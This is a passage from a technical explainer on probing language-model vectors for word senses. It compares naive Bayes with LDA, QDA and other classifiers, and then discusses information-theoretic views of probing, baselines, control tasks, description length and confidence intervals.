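Training calculates the classifier's settings directly from the examples, without a search. scikit-learn's *Naive Bayes* explains that P(s) is the share of training examples with sense s, and that the means and variances are maximum-likelihood estimates. For the dog sense of "bark", μ in dimension 7 is the average value of that dimension over the dog examples, and σ² is the average squared deviation from μ. The classifier for "bark" has 4,096 means and variances in all, and the one for the 14 senses of "shade" has 28,672.

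A product of 1,024 densities can be too small for a computer to store. If each were 0.2, the product would be about 10⁻⁷¹⁶. Programs therefore add logarithms, which gives the same ranking of the senses:

score(s) = log P(s) − Σ_j [ ½ log(2πσ²_sj) + (x_j − μ_sj)² / 2σ²_sj ].

The middle term penalises wide curves, which spread their probability over more values. The last term grows as the vector moves away from the sense's mean, measured relative to the variance.

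The formula fails if a variance is zero, so scikit-learn's *GaussianNB* adds a small amount to every variance, by default one billionth of the largest variance of any dimension. This amount is usually too small to matter, except for very rare senses.

### Classifying one vector by hand

Suppose "bark" has vectors of only two dimensions, and 60% of the training examples are dog sounds. The training data give these estimates:

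| Sense | Frequency | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog sound | 0.6 | mean 2, variance 1 | mean 1, variance 4 |
| Tree covering | 0.4 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 3, variance 1 |

A new occurrence has the vector (1.5, 3). Its score for each sense, using natural logarithms, is the sum of three parts:

| Part of the score | Dog sound | Tree covering | Dog minus tree |
|---|---|---|---|
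| Log frequency | −0.511 | −0.916 | +0.405 |
| Dimension 1 | −1.044 | −2.044 | +1.000 |
| Dimension 2 | −2.112 | −0.919 | −1.193 |
| Total | −3.667 | −3.879 | +0.212 |

The classifier chooses the dog sound, with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.212)), or about 55%. The two dimensions together slightly favour the tree, but the dog sound's higher frequency outweighs them. If the two senses were equally common, the classifier would label the same vector "tree covering". A probe's answers therefore depend partly on how often each sense occurs in the training set, even when the vectors are identical.

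### Evidence that counts more than once

When two dimensions carry the same information, naive Bayes counts it twice. Suppose two senses of "bark" are equally common, and every dimension has a mean of +1 for the dog sound and −1 for the tree covering, with a variance of 2 for both. The evidence from each dimension, meaning the difference between the two log densities, then equals the dimension's value.

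Consider the vector (1, 1, 1, −2), in which the first three dimensions are always copies of one another. The correct total counts the copied evidence once:

1 − 2 = −1, which favours the tree covering with a probability of 73%.

Naive Bayes counts it three times:

1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = +1, which favours the dog sound with a probability of 73%.

The effect on accuracy is smaller than this example suggests, because the copied and independent evidence usually agree. Under these assumptions, naive Bayes would be right 81% of the time and the best possible classifier 84%. With 100 copies instead of three, naive Bayes's accuracy would fall to 76%, about the same as if it ignored the independent dimension.

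Double counting does much more damage to the probabilities. If each of 1,024 dimensions favours the dog sound by only 0.02 in log odds, the total is about 20.5, or odds of nearly 800 million to one, even though much of that evidence may be repeated. scikit-learn's documentation warns users not to take the classifier's probabilities too seriously, although its choice of class is often good. The average probability from Gaussian naive Bayes is therefore a poor measure of how clearly a model separates two senses.

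### Noise that another dimension could remove

A dimension can be useful even if it has exactly the same distribution for every sense. Suppose the first dimension contains the sense, coded as +1 for a dog and −1 for a tree, plus a large amount of noise that reflects, say, how formal the passage is. The second dimension contains the same noise and a small error of its own:

x₁ = sense + noise
x₂ = noise + error.

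The noise and the error are both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The standard deviation is 3 for the noise and 0.5 for the error. The senses are equally common.

Subtracting the second dimension from the first removes the noise and leaves the sense minus a small error. Naive Bayes cannot discover this, because it examines x₂ separately and finds the same mean and variance for dogs and trees. It therefore relies on x₁ alone. Its accuracy is the probability that noise with a standard deviation of 3 does not push the value past zero:

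Φ(1/3) = 63%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also assumes normal distributions, but it estimates how the dimensions vary together. With enough training data, it finds a weighted difference close to x₁ − x₂ and reaches 98% accuracy on the same vectors and labels. A researcher who tried only naive Bayes might conclude that the model barely distinguishes the senses.

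### Senses that differ only in how dimensions combine

Naive Bayes can also miss a distinction completely. Suppose both dimensions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for both senses. For the dog sound, their correlation is +0.9, so they tend to be high or low together. For the tree covering, it is −0.9, so one tends to be high when the other is low.

Each dimension on its own has the same distribution for both senses, which leaves naive Bayes guessing, with an accuracy of 50%. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) gives each sense its own normal distribution with its own correlations. It learns to choose the dog sound when the two values have the same sign, and its accuracy is

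½ + arcsin(0.9)/π = 86%.

LDA does no better than naive Bayes here because it assumes the correlations are the same for both senses. Even the best straight boundary would reach only about 65% accuracy.

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, state that when two classes of language-model vectors follow normal distributions, a linear probe is sufficient if both classes vary in the same way around their means. Otherwise, the best boundary is quadratic. Real vectors may not be normally distributed, so this rule can help in choosing which classifiers to compare, but it doesn't guarantee how any of them will perform.

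### The choice of axes

The last example becomes easy for naive Bayes if the researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The new dimensions are

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

For the dog sound, u has a variance of 1.9 and v a variance of 0.1, and these are swapped for the tree covering. Within each sense, u and v are independent, so the naive assumption is now true and accuracy rises from 50% to 86%. The same rotation raises accuracy in the shared-noise example from 63% to 98%.

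Rotation does not change the distance or angle between any two vectors. Two models could arrange the occurrences of "bark" in the same geometric pattern and still get different scores from Gaussian naive Bayes because they use different axes. Likewise, a higher score at layer 12 than at layer 24 could mean that the senses are farther apart at layer 12, or only that the difference between them lines up better with individual dimensions. Researchers can check by repeating the test after a rotation, or by using a classifier that rotation does not affect, such as LDA.

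The scale of a dimension, by contrast, hardly matters. If a researcher multiplies every value in dimension 7 by 100, its means and standard deviations grow by the same factor, and the ranking of the senses stays the same. Unlike cosine similarity, Gaussian naive Bayes does not give a dimension extra influence just because its values are large.

The small amount that scikit-learn adds to each variance is the one exception. Suppose every dimension has a variance of 1 and the researcher multiplies one of them by 100,000. Its variance becomes 10 billion, so scikit-learn adds 10 to every variance. The other dimensions then have variances of 11 and contribute almost no evidence. Differences in scale that extreme are unlikely in a transformer's vectors.

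### Senses with few training examples

A sense with one training example has a variance of zero in every dimension, because one value does not deviate from its own average. After smoothing, if the largest variance is 1, each variance is a billionth and each standard deviation about 0.00003. The normal curve becomes a spike around the training example. A new vector that differs by 0.5 in a single dimension loses

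0.5² / (2 × 10⁻⁹) = 125 million

points from its score for that sense. The height of the spike is worth only about ten points per dimension compared with a curve of ordinary width. The classifier will therefore almost never choose the sense unless the new vector is practically identical to the training example, as it might be for a duplicated passage.

Two examples are hardly better than one. The two vectors will probably have nearly equal values in at least one of their 1,024 dimensions. If they differ by 0.002 there, the estimated standard deviation is 0.001, and a new vector one unit away loses 500,000 points in that dimension alone.

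The disadvantage shrinks as examples accumulate, but it lasts longer than one might expect. Suppose two senses have the same true means and variances, so a new vector fits both equally well, and one of them has a practically unlimited number of training examples. If the values are normally distributed, errors in the estimated means and variances lower the average score of the other sense by these amounts:

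| Training examples of the rarer sense | Average loss over 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 770 points |
| 18 | about 77 points |
| 125 | about 9 points |

"Shade" has an average of 18 training examples per sense, and "bark" has 125. Real differences between senses can also add up to many points over 1,024 dimensions, so the classifier may still recognize a sense with only 18 examples. But part of the lower accuracy for "shade" could come from how this classifier treats rare senses, regardless of what BERT represents.

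One remedy is to subtract each sense's mean from its examples, then estimate a single variance per dimension from all the senses together. Within each dimension, the curves for all senses then have the same width. Another remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation, so that one dimension with a large variance does not determine the amount of smoothing, and then increase the smoothing. A researcher should choose between these options using a validation set.

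### When ignoring correlations helps

Correlations can matter a lot, but they are hard to estimate because there are so many of them. A set of 1,024 dimensions has 1,024 variances and 523,776 pairwise covariances, and Cevoli and colleagues had about 250 training vectors per word.

LDA has to invert the matrix that contains these estimates. According to lecture notes from the University of Oxford, the matrix is singular when there are more dimensions than examples, so it has no inverse. In some directions, the training vectors don't vary within a sense, so the classifier can't determine how much weight to give differences in those directions. In the notes, naive Bayes is described as an extreme solution that sets every covariance to zero and keeps only the variances.

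Ignoring the correlations can work better than trying to use them all. In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) compared the two approaches for two normally distributed classes with the same covariances. Their version of LDA that used all the correlations replaced the missing inverse with the pseudoinverse, a standard substitute. They proved that this version's worst-case error approaches 50%, the same as guessing, as the number of dimensions per training example grows without limit.

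Naive Bayes has a better guarantee. It only needs the number of examples to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of dimensions. Its worst-case error then approaches

1 − Φ(c√K / (1 + K)).

Here c is the distance between the two class means after allowing for variances and correlations. K measures how strongly the dimensions are correlated. When every dimension is scaled to a variance of 1, K is the variance in the direction where the vectors vary most, divided by the variance in the direction where they vary least. K is 1 if the dimensions are uncorrelated, and the formula then gives the lowest error any classifier could achieve.

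If c is 4, the lowest possible error is 2.3%, while the worst-case error of naive Bayes is about 12.5% when K is 10 and 24% when K is 30. Bickel and Levina estimate that K is roughly 30 in a set of gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Naive Bayes did much better on that data than the full discriminant.

The guarantee weakens when correlations are widespread. In the shared-noise example, K is about 146, and the error of naive Bayes equals the worst case given by the formula, 37%. Even small correlations can raise the worst-case error substantially if they affect every pair of dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions and a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, K is about 115, so naive Bayes could have an error of 36% where the best classifier had 2.3%. Bickel and Levina show that with equal correlations like these, the worst-case error of naive Bayes also approaches 50% as dimensions are added.

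Bickel and Levina's theorem is a reason to take naive Bayes seriously for a dataset the size of the "bark" study, but it does not show that naive Bayes was the best choice there. The theorem concerns worst cases and very large numbers. It also assumes that both classes have the same variances, while scikit-learn's naive Bayes estimates them separately for each class. Girard (2008) also notes in *High dimensional gaussian classification* that Bickel and Levina did not study QDA, which must estimate a full set of correlations for every class.

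Researchers can also use shrinkage, a compromise that reduces the estimated covariances without setting them all to zero. In scikit-learn's *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a shrinkage of 0 keeps the original estimates and a shrinkage of 1 keeps only the variances; scikit-learn can also set the value automatically. LDA's default method uses no shrinkage even when there are more dimensions than examples, so a poor result with the default settings is weak evidence that the senses are hard to separate.

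Zhu and Khalili faced the same problem with vectors of 4,096 dimensions, the size used by Llama-3-8B. A full quadratic probe for them has about 16.7 million weights for pairs of dimensions. They describe two ways to make the estimates manageable: shrinking each class's covariances towards a simpler pattern, or restricting the quadratic part to a few directions. With maximum shrinkage, the first method reduces to comparing the two class averages.

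### Other simple classifiers

The table compares Gaussian naive Bayes with six alternatives. The percentages are the accuracies each classifier would reach in the two examples above with plenty of training data. Nearest neighbours would also need to compare each vector with many neighbours to reach its figures.

| Classifier | How it chooses a sense | Shared noise | Opposite correlations | Main problem with few examples |
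|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | The sense with the closest average vector | 63% | 50% | Averages for rare senses are imprecise |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | A separate normal curve for each dimension | 63% | 50% | Rare senses get unreliable variances |
| LDA | The closest average after allowing for correlations, assumed equal for all senses | 98% | 50% | Needs shrinkage |
| QDA | A normal distribution with separate correlations for each sense | 98% | 86% | Needs shrinkage even more than LDA |
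| Logistic regression | A weighted sum of the dimensions, with weights fitted to the labels | 98% | 50% | Can fit arbitrary labels unless large weights carry a penalty |
| Nearest neighbours | The commonest sense among the most similar training vectors | about 98% | about 86% | Common senses outvote rare ones |
| Small neural network | Several weighted sums combined through a curved function | about 98% | about 86% | Can memorise the training data; results vary with settings |

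scikit-learn points out how closely some of these are related. Gaussian naive Bayes is QDA with all the correlations set to zero. LDA is equivalent to rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction within a sense, then choosing the nearest average, with an adjustment for how common each sense is.

Logistic regression makes no assumption about the distribution of the vectors. It adjusts its weights to make the training labels as probable as possible. Naive Bayes often needs fewer examples to reach its best accuracy, but logistic regression tends to overtake it as the training set grows. The more accurate classifier at 250 examples could therefore be the less accurate one at 2,500.

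Methods that assume normal distributions are also sensitive to data that do not fit that assumption. *FEMDA* (Houdouin, Jonckheere and Pascal, 2023) reviews research on this going back to a 1966 study of mislabelled training examples. A 1979 study found that QDA makes more errors when the data are strongly skewed. A few dog examples labelled "tree covering" may barely move the tree average, but they can noticeably increase the variance in the dimensions that distinguish dogs from trees. Labels from translation software therefore need particular care with these classifiers.

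A classifier can recover some of the lost information without estimating every correlation at once. In *Pairwise local Fisher and Naive Bayes*, Otneim, Jullum and Tjøstheim (2018) extended naive Bayes and the linear discriminant by modelling the dependence between pairs of variables. They report significant improvements over the standard versions.

If logistic regression identifies word senses much more accurately than naive Bayes, the senses can probably be distinguished using a weighted sum of correlated dimensions in the representation.

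Because of these failures, the 84% accuracy for "shade" is not a reliable estimate of how much information BERT's vectors contain about the word's senses. The 98% for "bark" is unaffected, since naive Bayes reached it despite its assumption.

### Why a vector cannot contain more than its text

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the model. The paper starts from the idea that, if a stronger classifier can find more, researchers should use the strongest one available to measure everything the vectors contain.

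They measure what a vector R contains about a property T, such as a word's sense, by their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before we know the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. Apart from sampling error in the test, a probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so subtracting its estimate from H(T) gives a lower limit on the mutual information. The probe that predicts best gives the closest estimate, which is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend using it however complex it is.

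Their main argument has two steps. The first uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that says processing data cannot add information about anything else. BERT computes its vectors from the text by a fixed procedure. If S is the text, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

The second step assumes that BERT never gives two different texts the same vector. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work out the text from the vector, so no information is lost and the two quantities are equal. If a reader could tell from a passage that "bark" refers to a tree, we therefore know before training a probe that the vector contains that information too.

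Pimentel and colleagues call the assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to get exactly the same vector. They ignore the limited precision of a computer's numbers. The argument would apply equally to a model with random weights, provided it also gave different texts different vectors, but not to BERT's input table, where every "bark" has the same vector.

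Later work supports the assumption for left-to-right models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that such models map different prompts to different internal vectors, even though individual parts of a transformer can discard information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the proof's conditions hold for GPT-2, and that the difficulty is recovering the text efficiently. In such a model, the vector at "bark" is computed only from the text up to and including "bark", so the argument applies only to that text.

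The experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far practice is from a perfect probe. They trained neural networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, either from multilingual BERT's contextual embeddings or from fastText, which supplies static vectors. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less than the static ones, because the word itself can be recovered from them. But the estimates favoured BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. (One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.)

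Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set. The results reflect how much information the networks could extract given the available examples, which was less than the vectors contained. They accept that BERT may make information easier to extract, and recommend that future work define ease of extraction precisely. They mention one possible definition, published two months earlier.

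### Information that a particular classifier can use

That definition comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which uses the example of an encrypted message. In the usual mathematical sense, the message contains information about the sender's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone else. Decrypting the message adds no information in the usual sense but makes the existing information usable.

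To define usable information, Xu and colleagues first choose a predictive family V, which is the set of prediction rules that a classifier may use. A rule f takes an input x and returns a probability for each possible answer. The family must also let the classifier ignore the input and give the same probabilities every time. The uncertainty that remains without and with the input is then

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[∅](y)

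H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y),

where y is the correct answer and ∅ means no input. (Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, a lowest value that the rules may only approach.) The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

For a word-sense probe, X is the vector, Y is the sense label and V might be all linear classifiers. If V contains every possible rule, the definition gives ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, processing X can increase the result. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data-processing inequality because processing only makes existing information easier to use, just as embeddings are easier to learn from than short sequences of words.

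The example of opposite correlations shows this on a small scale. Before the rotation, no rule that adds up separate evidence from each dimension can get any information about the sense from the vectors. After the rotation, such a rule can, even though the rotation is reversible and adds no information. A transformer may do something similar on a much larger scale when it turns the words around "bark" into a vector from which a simple classifier can predict the sense.

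This answers the objection that probing is pointless. We learn little from finding that BERT's vectors contain information about word senses if the text also contains it. We learn more from finding that a linear classifier can use this information, because that could have been false. *Conditional probing* (2021) adapts the definition to measure what a representation adds to a baseline, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as information relative to an observer.

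Usable information is defined by the best rule in a family, so it can differ from the score of a real probe, which has to find a good rule from limited data with a particular training method. In the shared-noise example, Gaussian naive Bayes could represent the successful rule if its means and variances were set by hand. Its training method never finds that rule because it estimates each dimension separately, so the 63% understates what its family of rules could achieve. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of usable information usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, but can be larger for more complex families.

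The definition also lets the researcher choose the family. Pimentel and colleagues mention one reason to prefer simple probes, that they may show whether information is in a form that later processing could easily use. In a transformer, the next layer's attention mechanism begins by computing weighted sums of the dimensions, so it could subtract shared noise as easily as LDA does. By this standard, linear classifiers are a more natural family than Gaussian naive Bayes, whose success depends on how the sense lines up with individual axes. Researchers who use naive Bayes because it is fast and works with few examples can add logistic regression or LDA with shrinkage on the same split with almost no extra work.

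## Baselines, controls and sampling error

An accuracy of 94% means little if a program that ignored the vectors would score 93%. Researchers therefore compare a probe with simpler methods or with the same probe after changing one part of the test. Each comparison rules out a different explanation for a high score.

| Comparison | What the researcher does | What it means if the probe scores clearly higher |
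|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | Always gives the commonest answer | The probe uses information about individual occurrences |
| Text-only classifier | Trains a classifier on the surrounding words | The sense is easier to predict from the vectors than from the words in that form |
| Vector before context | Uses the word's row in the input table | The model's layers have added information from the context |
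| Untrained network | Replaces the learned weights with random ones | Training has made the sense easier to decode |
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels at random | The score depends on a real link between vectors and labels |
| Random projection | Reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions, in random directions | The reduction has lost information that the probe could use |

### The most frequent sense

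The most-frequent-sense baseline requires only a count of the labels. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a probe had to name the last digit of the largest number in a question and was right 40.8% of the time. Always answering with the most common digit also scores exactly 40.8%. Without this baseline, the probe would look much better than it is, because random guessing among ten digits would be right only 10% of the time.

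A probe with 94% accuracy makes 88% fewer errors than the baseline if the two senses of "bark" are equally common, but only 40% fewer if one sense makes up 90% of the occurrences.

Coenen and colleagues reported this baseline in 2019, when they tested the smaller version of BERT with the nearest-centroid method, using SemCor for training and a standard set of texts for testing. BERT's F1 was 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. This beat the best published result at the time, but closed only 18% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. As in the ELMo study, words missing from the training data received a default sense.

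Coenen and colleagues list ELMo's score as 70.1, while Peters and colleagues had reported 69.0 for its better layer. BERT's lead over ELMo was therefore one or two points, much smaller than its lead over the baseline.

### Random projections

Coenen and colleagues also asked whether BERT stores word senses in a small part of its 768-dimensional space. They trained a matrix that reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions while making vectors with the same sense more similar and those with different senses less similar. As a control, they used a random matrix of the same size.

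| Dimensions kept | Trained projection | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26% | 70.74% |
| 512 | 71.52% | 70.51% |
| 256 | 71.29% | 69.92% |
| 128 | 71.21% | 69.56% |
| 64 | 70.19% | 68.00% |
| 32 | 68.01% | 64.62% |
| 16 | 65.34% | 61.01% |

With 128 dimensions, the trained projection did as well as the original vectors, but a projection onto 128 random directions was only 1.65 points worse. The trained projection's result is therefore weak evidence that word senses occupy a small subspace, because most of its performance didn't depend on which directions were chosen. The difference grew to 4.33 points at 16 dimensions, which is better evidence that some directions matter more than others, though only the trained projection had learned from sense labels.

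Randomly projected vectors are a poor baseline for vectors without information, because a random projection roughly preserves the distances between vectors. It preserves them more accurately when it keeps more dimensions. If a probe does nearly as well after a random projection, the information may be spread over many dimensions.

### Classifiers that see only the text

A text-only baseline is usually much harder to beat than always guessing the most frequent sense. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four open models to predict what a user's request would require, such as finding information or changing a record. Their main test set had eight equally common classes, so random guessing would score 12.5%. The probes scored 92.5% to 94.8%, and three text baselines scored 83.3% to 86.0%. The wording of the requests was therefore enough to achieve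 most of the probes' advantage over guessing.

The researchers also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentioned a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request already included the number needed to answer it. On these requests, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the baselines 36% to 39%. The vectors evidently made some information easier to use than the text baselines did, but the probes were also sensitive to misleading words.

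One of those baselines was E5, a transformer that turns a whole text into a vector. Beating E5 shows an advantage over another transformer's vectors, which is different from beating a simple word count.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, found a less consistent advantage for probes. They probed five models for judgements about people in short stories, such as whether someone had acted intentionally. In most layers of three of the models, the probes beat a classifier based on word frequencies.

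A stronger baseline can reverse a conclusion. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for the last letter of a word. They compared prompts that asked for the letter with sentences that only mentioned the word. When the baseline was always guessing the most frequent answer, the final position in the sentences that only mentioned the word retained about half of the signal (0.503). None of the signal remained (−0.009) above a stricter baseline, the best of several predictors that used only facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contained.

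Their own sampling had also created a shortcut in another task, counting how often a letter occurs in a word. They had balanced the answers, but a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word. A predictor that used only word length scored 43.9%, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most common answer. After they balanced length as well, predictors based on the word alone still reached 61%, because the letter being counted and the number of repeated letters also helped predict the answer. Controlling for those two factors lowered the figure to 40.4%.

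Balancing the senses of "bark" can cause similar problems. If most of the extra dog examples come from novels and most of the tree examples from gardening magazines, the labels are equally common but the texts differ. A text-only classifier using the same training and test passages would show how much those differences help classification.

An obvious baseline for the "bark" study would be a naive Bayes classifier that uses the neighbouring words, like the one Gale and colleagues tested in 1992. Judging by their results, it might score close to BERT's 94% on these passages. A fair comparison would give this classifier only the words that the model could use. For a left-to-right model, those are the words up to and including "bark".

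### Vectors without context and networks without training

A probe given only the vector for "bark" from the model's input table should score no higher than the most-frequent-sense baseline. If it scores higher, its inputs must differ between occurrences. The researcher may have included "barks", which has its own token and may refer to dogs more often, or saved the vectors after BERT added position information.

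A different baseline is the average of the input vectors of all the words in a passage. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) probed Llama-3-8B for whether a text involved concepts such as ambition. Accuracy was close to 50%, as expected, with only the last token's input vector, but it rose to 87% for ambition with the average of all the input vectors, although no layer of the model had yet processed the text. The average depends on which words are present but not on their order, so it works as a text-only baseline. Loureiro and colleagues made a related comparison for their twenty nouns, using a linear classifier on static fastText vectors.

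Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, built sentences in which this kind of baseline would fail at every position but one. For example, they tested whether the vector for "questioned" in "The lawyer questioned the judge" revealed that the subject was singular. They used past-tense verbs, which have the same form for singular and plural subjects, and confirmed that static vectors for the other words predicted the answer no better than chance. BERT, ELMo and the left-to-right model GPT still encoded much of the information at other positions, but a probe on BERT's vectors at those positions recovered the subject's gender only about 75% of the time.

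This design shows that information has moved from one word's vector to another's. A classifier that saw the whole sentence could predict the answer from the word "lawyer", so the design doesn't show that the model computed anything beyond the words themselves.

Even in an untrained transformer with random weights, attention mixes the vectors of neighbouring words, so the vector at "bark" can contain traces of "dog" or "tree". Comparing trained and untrained networks shows what training adds beyond the effect of the architecture.

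*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) made this comparison with a transformer that reads a whole number in base 8, then halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. The probes' targets were the input's remainder after division by 16 and the leading digit of the result.

| Information given to the probe | Remainder | Leading digit of the result |
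|---|---|---|
| The input digits | 100% | 60.7% |
| Vectors from an untrained network | 100% | 85.2% |
| Vectors from the trained network | 100% | 99.5% |

The last two input digits determine the remainder, so the perfect score for it is not evidence of learning. The leading digit of the result depends on several input digits, and the trained network has a clear advantage on it. However, an untrained network also achieved much of the improvement over the input digits. The paper's recommendation is to compare probe accuracy with both baselines, the input digits and an untrained network, before treating it as evidence of learning.

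### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe may learn a task by memorising labels for individual words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and used it for every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might always be labelled a verb, for example. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

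"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On vectors from ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and a neural network predicted parts of speech almost equally well but differed greatly in selectivity.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
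| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The larger network gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorising. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may have relied on word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer.

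*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random labels do not prevent the representation from helping the probe. The control labels depend on word identity, which the vectors contain, so high control accuracy can reflect the vectors as well as the probe. In the paper, a probe that prompted a language model scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, although other tests suggested that it had little capacity to learn a task by itself.

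Selectivity is still used: *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied it to parts of speech, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes. According to the review, high selectivity means that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong for word senses, because a probe could have high selectivity by detecting words that are common near one sense, and the control task does not test for this.

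### Random labels when every occurrence is the same word

Hewitt and Liang's design does not work for a study of "bark" alone, because every occurrence is the same word and would get the same random label. A probe could score 100% on the control task by always giving that label, so the selectivity of the 94% probe would be −6 points whatever the vectors contained.

Shuffling the labels among individual occurrences is the simplest alternative. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used it for facts about geography, repeating the shuffle ten times and averaging the scores. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still clearly beats the most-frequent-sense baseline on held-out occurrences, the procedure probably contains a mistake. The probes in the study by Yu and colleagues stayed near chance in this test.

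Passing the shuffled-label test does not rule out leakage between documents. Suppose a probe identifies which novel a passage comes from and predicts the sense that the word had in that novel's training passages. Shuffling individual labels breaks the link between novels and senses, so this probe's accuracy would also fall to chance, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the probe had learned the sense.

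A more informative control assigns random labels based on another feature that the probe might be recognising instead of the property being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this approach with vectors from successive positions in a model's written reasoning. The probes predicted whether transferring a vector would lead to the right answer. Transfers from earlier positions did so more often. One control gave all vectors from a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same position. The probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases the paper highlights, so they had learned more than position.

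A researcher studying "bark" could adapt these controls in three ways:

- Choose a random sense for each document and use it for every "bark" in that document. With a random split, a probe can predict these labels only by recognising documents, so a score above chance measures that ability. With a grouped split, the score should fall to chance.
- Shuffle the real labels within each document. This can work for "shade", but it hardly changes the labels for "bark", because nearly every document uses only one of its senses.
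- Choose a random sense for each word that comes just before "bark", so that every "tree bark" gets one label and every "loud bark" another. This measures how well the probe can memorise labels for neighbouring words, and is the closest equivalent to the original control task.

The researcher should measure accuracy on held-out occurrences, because a linear classifier can usually fit 250 training vectors of 1,024 dimensions even when their labels are random.

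### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort with an imaginary message. Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label y for a vector x a probability p(y | x), sending that label costs

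−log₂ p(y | x) bits.

If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 50%, Alice needs one bit to send that label, and if it gives 99%, she needs about 0.014 bits. But Bob also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits to send. With online coding, Alice doesn't have to send the probe. She sends the first block of labels without any prediction, and she and Bob both train the same probe on that block. They use it for the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

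Here is an invented example with 500 occurrences of "bark" and vectors from two layers:

| Labels sent | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1.0 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 51–100 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.9 | 45 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 201–500 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.2 | 60 |
| All | | 165 | | 215 |

Both layers end up equally good, so a test after full training would show no difference between them. The shorter message for layer A shows that a probe can learn the senses from fewer examples with that layer. Sending the labels without any probe would take 500 bits.

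Voita and Titov compared accuracy with description length on part-of-speech labels, using ELMo's context-free input vectors. A neural network probe scored 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random labels and only 93.7% on the real ones. Description length, measured with online coding, was 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of ten versions of the probe, and description length for none. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. On another dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% for a random one, but the description length was about 50% greater for the random layer.

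*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the method. Like usable information, it measures how much information a particular kind of classifier can extract from the vectors, but it also accounts for how difficult the learning is. It doesn't show which cue the probe learned. If "dog" or "tree" appears near most occurrences of "bark", a probe that detects those two words could also produce a short message.

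Gaussian naive Bayes is a poor choice for measuring description length, which requires sensible probabilities. If the classifier gives odds of 800 million to one against the correct label, encoding that label takes about 30 bits. Fifteen such errors among 250 test occurrences would add about 440 bits, while sending all 250 labels without a probe would need only 250. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is safer.

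### How precise an accuracy is

A different sample of test passages would give a somewhat different accuracy. If a probe has accuracy a on n independent test occurrences, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

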